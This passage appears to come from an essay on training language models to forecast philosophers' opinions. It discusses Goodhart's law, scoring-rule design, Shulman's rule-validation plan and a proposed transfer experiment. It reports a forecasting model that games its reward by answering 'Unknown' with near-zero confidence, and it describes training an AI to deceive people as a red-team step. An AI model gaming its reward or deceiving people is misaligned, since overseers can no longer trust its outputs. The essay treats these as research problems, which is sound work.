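Some insight does not improve a model's score at any practical horizon. Suppose a correct view has 5 percent support today, will still have 5 percent in ten years, and will reach 70 percent in sixty. The best forecast on a ten-year question is 5 percent, whether or not the model recognises that the view is correct. If the model does recognise this and therefore forecasts 25 percent, its penalty is (0.25 − 0.05)², or 0.04. Training would teach this model to expect good arguments to change opinion less. In 1917, Punnett's arithmetic against sterilisation was in roughly the same position as this view.

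### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, while writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this idea, now called Goodhart's law, its best-known wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Among models not specially trained to forecast philosophers' opinions, the best forecasters may well be the best philosophers too, since general ability helps with both. Forecasting would then be a reasonable test of philosophical ability. But training a model on its forecasting score reinforces whatever raises that score, and in the example above most of the possible gains come from tracking cohorts and prestige. A model could become far better at predicting philosophers' opinions without improving at philosophy, so its score would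 no longer be a sign of philosophical ability.

When Chandak and colleagues trained a model to forecast answers to news questions, with a version of the Brier score as its only reward, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40 percent of samples. Under that score, an answer given with zero confidence earns nothing, and a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns only 0.0025 on average. Adding a separate reward for correct answers cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4 percent. The scoring rule was proper, so misreporting confidence could not raise the model's expected reward, but attempting hard questions raised it very little. A model trained to predict philosophers' views could similarly settle on forecasting no change, which is usually nearly right.

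### Forecasting a view and holding it

A model may predict that a view will become popular and still think it mistaken, like the person in 1930 who disapproved of contraception but expected most people to accept it. It could forecast that in 2036, 60 percent of philosophers will accept that insects have moral standing, and also say that the popular argument for this view is bad.

Training on forecasts scores only the model's prediction of what philosophers will believe, not its own view. If its own view doesn't change, training has made it a better forecaster but not a better philosopher. If its own view drifts toward its forecasts, training has taught it to agree with future majorities, including when they follow a fashion. It isn't obvious which would happen, and a developer should check by asking the model for both its forecast and its own view before and after training.

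A developer could collect cases where the model predicts that most philosophers will accept a view but judges the view mistaken, and ask for its reasons. Philosophers could examine those reasons immediately. Many would probably be poor, but some might be objections that the profession would otherwise take decades to find.

The model's stated view may also differ from the one that guides its behaviour. Carlsmith hopes that transparency tools will let people check whether an AI reasons in ways they trust, without having to judge its conclusions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) takes a step in this direction by examining whether a model's internal activity contains information about correctness that its stated confidence misses. It tests this on mathematics, where researchers know the right answers. A developer could similarly use past surveys to look for an internal signal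 of "most philosophers will accept this", but philosophy has no answer key for finding a signal of "this is true".

### Changing what the reward pays for

A developer could pay extra for early forecasts of refutations that few people expected. This is harder than it sounds, because a bonus can make a proper scoring rule improper. Suppose the squared penalty counts ten times as much when a refutation does succeed. A forecaster who thinks the chance is p then does best by reporting

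10p ÷ (10p + 1 − p)

so someone who believes 5 percent should report 34 percent. The developer can avoid this by fixing the weight before anyone knows the outcome. For example, every question about a new objection to a theory with at least 70 percent support could count ten times as much, whether or not the objection succeeds. Philosophers don't refute many popular theories, though, so the model would have few successes to learn from.

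The developer could also stop rewarding the AI for what sociology alone can predict, by putting a cohort model's forecast in the prompt so that the AI gains nothing by working it out again. Subtracting the cohort model's score from the reward would have no effect on training, as with the no-change baseline. With the forecast in the prompt, arguments would explain 1.6 of the remaining 9.6 points of squared error in the example above, or 17 percent instead of 10.

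Matched pairs might work better. The developer would find two objections that philosophers from similar departments published in the same year, in similar journals, against theories with similar support. The model would predict which objection will persuade more specialists. Most effects of prestige and hiring would cancel out, so the quality of the objections would explain more of the difference. But both this method and the cohort correction can also remove some of the effect of good arguments. A department may have become prestigious partly by producing good arguments, and an argument that persuades students will look like a cohort effect.

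The developer could also require the model to name the argument that will persuade people. In 1946, it would have had to predict that Ayer's criterion would lose support because any statement could still pass it with the right extra premise. Later surveys could ask philosophers who changed their minds which argument convinced them, although people often misremember their reasons. This requirement would make it much harder for a model to score well from hiring data alone, but the model would score as well for predicting the success of a persuasive bad argument as for predicting that of a good one.

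Human philosophers could grade the named arguments without waiting. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can produce. He proposes an "escalating ladder" in which philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, without requiring agreement, and each generation's best systems grade the next. If this works, developers hardly need forecasts of opinion. But if it fails, philosophers would start by rewarding whatever impresses them today, which is the problem forecasting was meant to solve.

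### Shulman's plan

A developer could also leave the model's training alone and use forecasting only to choose between ways of reasoning. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, described a plan of this kind in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. In outline:

1. Write rules of good reasoning in ordinary language. One of his examples is to ask how you would judge a claim if it favoured the other political side.
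2. Have AI systems follow the rules, and have other AI systems check that they do. Anthropic's constitutional AI method already uses written rules in this way.
3. Measure which rules lead to better answers on questions whose answers people can know.
4. Keep the set of rules small and simple, because a long enough list could just contain the answers.
5. Train an AI to deceive people while following the rules, and improve the rules until it fails.
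6. Apply the rules to harder subjects, including philosophy. To validate them, test whether they would have allowed someone with the data of 1900 to forecast, say, quantum mechanics.

Shulman cites science as evidence that a simple rule can make a big difference. He says only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, and he says these replicate about as often as they should.

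Choosing between methods also optimizes for the score much less than training does. Suppose a developer compares ten sets of rules, and the correlation between forecasting score and philosophical quality is 0.3. The best of ten scores will typically be about 1.54 standard deviations above average, so the winner's expected philosophical quality is about 0.46 standard deviations above average (0.3 × 1.54). This gain is modest, but the rules haven't gone through thousands of rounds of training to fit the score.

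Bentham's Bulldog, who calls this "the Carl plan", defends it mainly by comparison with the alternatives. He argues that if we can't rely on the methods that do best on checkable questions, it is hard to see what would assure us that an AI had the right answers. He also suggests combining the answers of several of the best systems to reduce the effect of any one method's quirks.

He admits that good reasoning may be different where nobody can check the answers. In checkable fields it may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, while in ethics the starting intuitions may matter most. A reader commenting on his Forethought essay takes nearly the opposite view, that ethics is empirical and that neither humans nor AI could advance it much by thinking alone.

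A more specific worry is that the test can't compare the rules that matter most to philosophy. On a thousand questions about elections and prices, a rule that favours intuitions about particular cases might earn a Brier score of 0.181 and one that favours general principles 0.183. That difference could easily be chance, but the two rules might give opposite answers about whether to push a man off a bridge to save five people. The developer would then be choosing an ethical method more or less at random.

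Forecasting philosophers' opinions would help test rules for treating intuitions, because it is one of the few checkable tasks where those rules should affect the score. But the rules that score best might just be the ones that best imitate how philosophers treat intuitions. Their success would reassure someone who already trusts philosophers' methods, but it would give a sceptic no new evidence.

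Shulman cites the decline of the divine right of kings and the expansion of women's rights as historical support, and says that we have liked how better reasoning changed society's values. This is some evidence, especially where the old views depended on false factual claims, such as that women didn't want to enter the professions that excluded them. But we judge those changes by the values they produced, and people would probably also approve of their own values after a change for the worse.

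### Weak and strong philosophical competence

People who write about AI safety sometimes distinguish weak from strong philosophical competence. Weak competence is skill at complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can test yet, where clear thinking leads to better predictions. One such question is whether well-informed people would later regret letting an AI carry out a certain plan. Strong competence is skill at all philosophical questions, including those that seem to have no empirical answer, such as whether moral facts exist.

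Developers can select for weak competence by setting up small cases where they know the answer and the model doesn't. They also have a commercial reason to, because the skill is useful in many jobs. Shulman's plan therefore seems a promising route to weak competence, whether or not it leads any further.

Predicting whether 70 percent of philosophers will accept compatibilism in 2045 requires only weak competence, because the question is empirical, but answering whether people have free will may require strong competence. A good record on survey questions is evidence of strong competence only if strong competence tends to develop from weak competence.

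Even weak competence may not generalise as its definition suggests. Skill in high-energy physics arguably meets the definition, but a brilliant physicist could misjudge what people would regret. A model's success in several unrelated fields it had never trained on would be better evidence of a general ability.

### Testing whether the skill transfers

Recent work suggests that some reasoning skills transfer to tasks outside a model's training. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) reports substantial gains on mathematics tests after training on non-mathematical questions. In *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), models trained only on mathematics scored higher on tests of logic, factual knowledge and coding when trained with a method that rewards intermediate steps than with GRPO. That comparison doesn't show how much either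 method improved scores over the untrained model's.

Part of an apparent gain can be superficial. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on some tasks in a field and tested them on others in the same field. It attributes part of the sharp early improvement to learning the required answer format, though it also finds real gains in reasoning. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) notes that earlier work mostly trained and tested models within a single field or type of task. Chandak and colleagues' work is closest to the present question because they trained on forecasts, but the transfer they found was in calibration, and they didn't test whether their model got better at finding flaws in arguments.

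Nobody appears to have tested whether training on opinion forecasts improves that skill. An experiment could start with four copies of one model. The developer would leave one copy alone and train each of the others on the same number of questions:

- **Opinion with arguments:** the model predicts changes in opinion after reading the main arguments on each side.
- **Opinion without arguments:** it predicts the same changes from past percentages and facts about who is joining and leaving the group.
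- **News:** it predicts ordinary events.

Surveys of philosophers wouldn't contain enough questions, so the developer would also need surveys of the public and of experts in other fields. All four copies would then read short philosophical arguments, half of them containing one planted flaw. For example, an argument might move from "every event has a cause" to "a single cause produced every event". Logicians would confirm that the other half were valid. Each copy would say whether each argument was flawed and, if so, identify the faulty step.

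| Result on the flaw test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the copy that read arguments improves | Predicting opinion taught it to judge arguments |
| All three trained copies improve equally | Forecasting practice helps in general, or the copies learned the answer format |
| No copy improves, but their forecasts do | They learned trends and base rates |
| The opinion copies get worse | They now treat popularity as a sign of a good argument |

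If the untrained copy gets 70 percent of arguments right and each copy is tested on different arguments, the developer would need about 1,250 arguments per copy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 75 percent. Testing every copy on the same arguments reduces this to about 470, provided that exactly one of the two copies being compared is right on about 15 percent of them. The developer should also repeat each kind of training several times, because results vary between runs.

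The reverse experiment would be easier to run, because developers can produce as many flawed arguments as they need. They would train a copy of the model to find flaws, then test whether it predicts changes in philosophers' opinions better than the original does. If the copy became much better at judging arguments but barely better at forecasting, then training on forecasts would do little to reward a model for judging arguments well.
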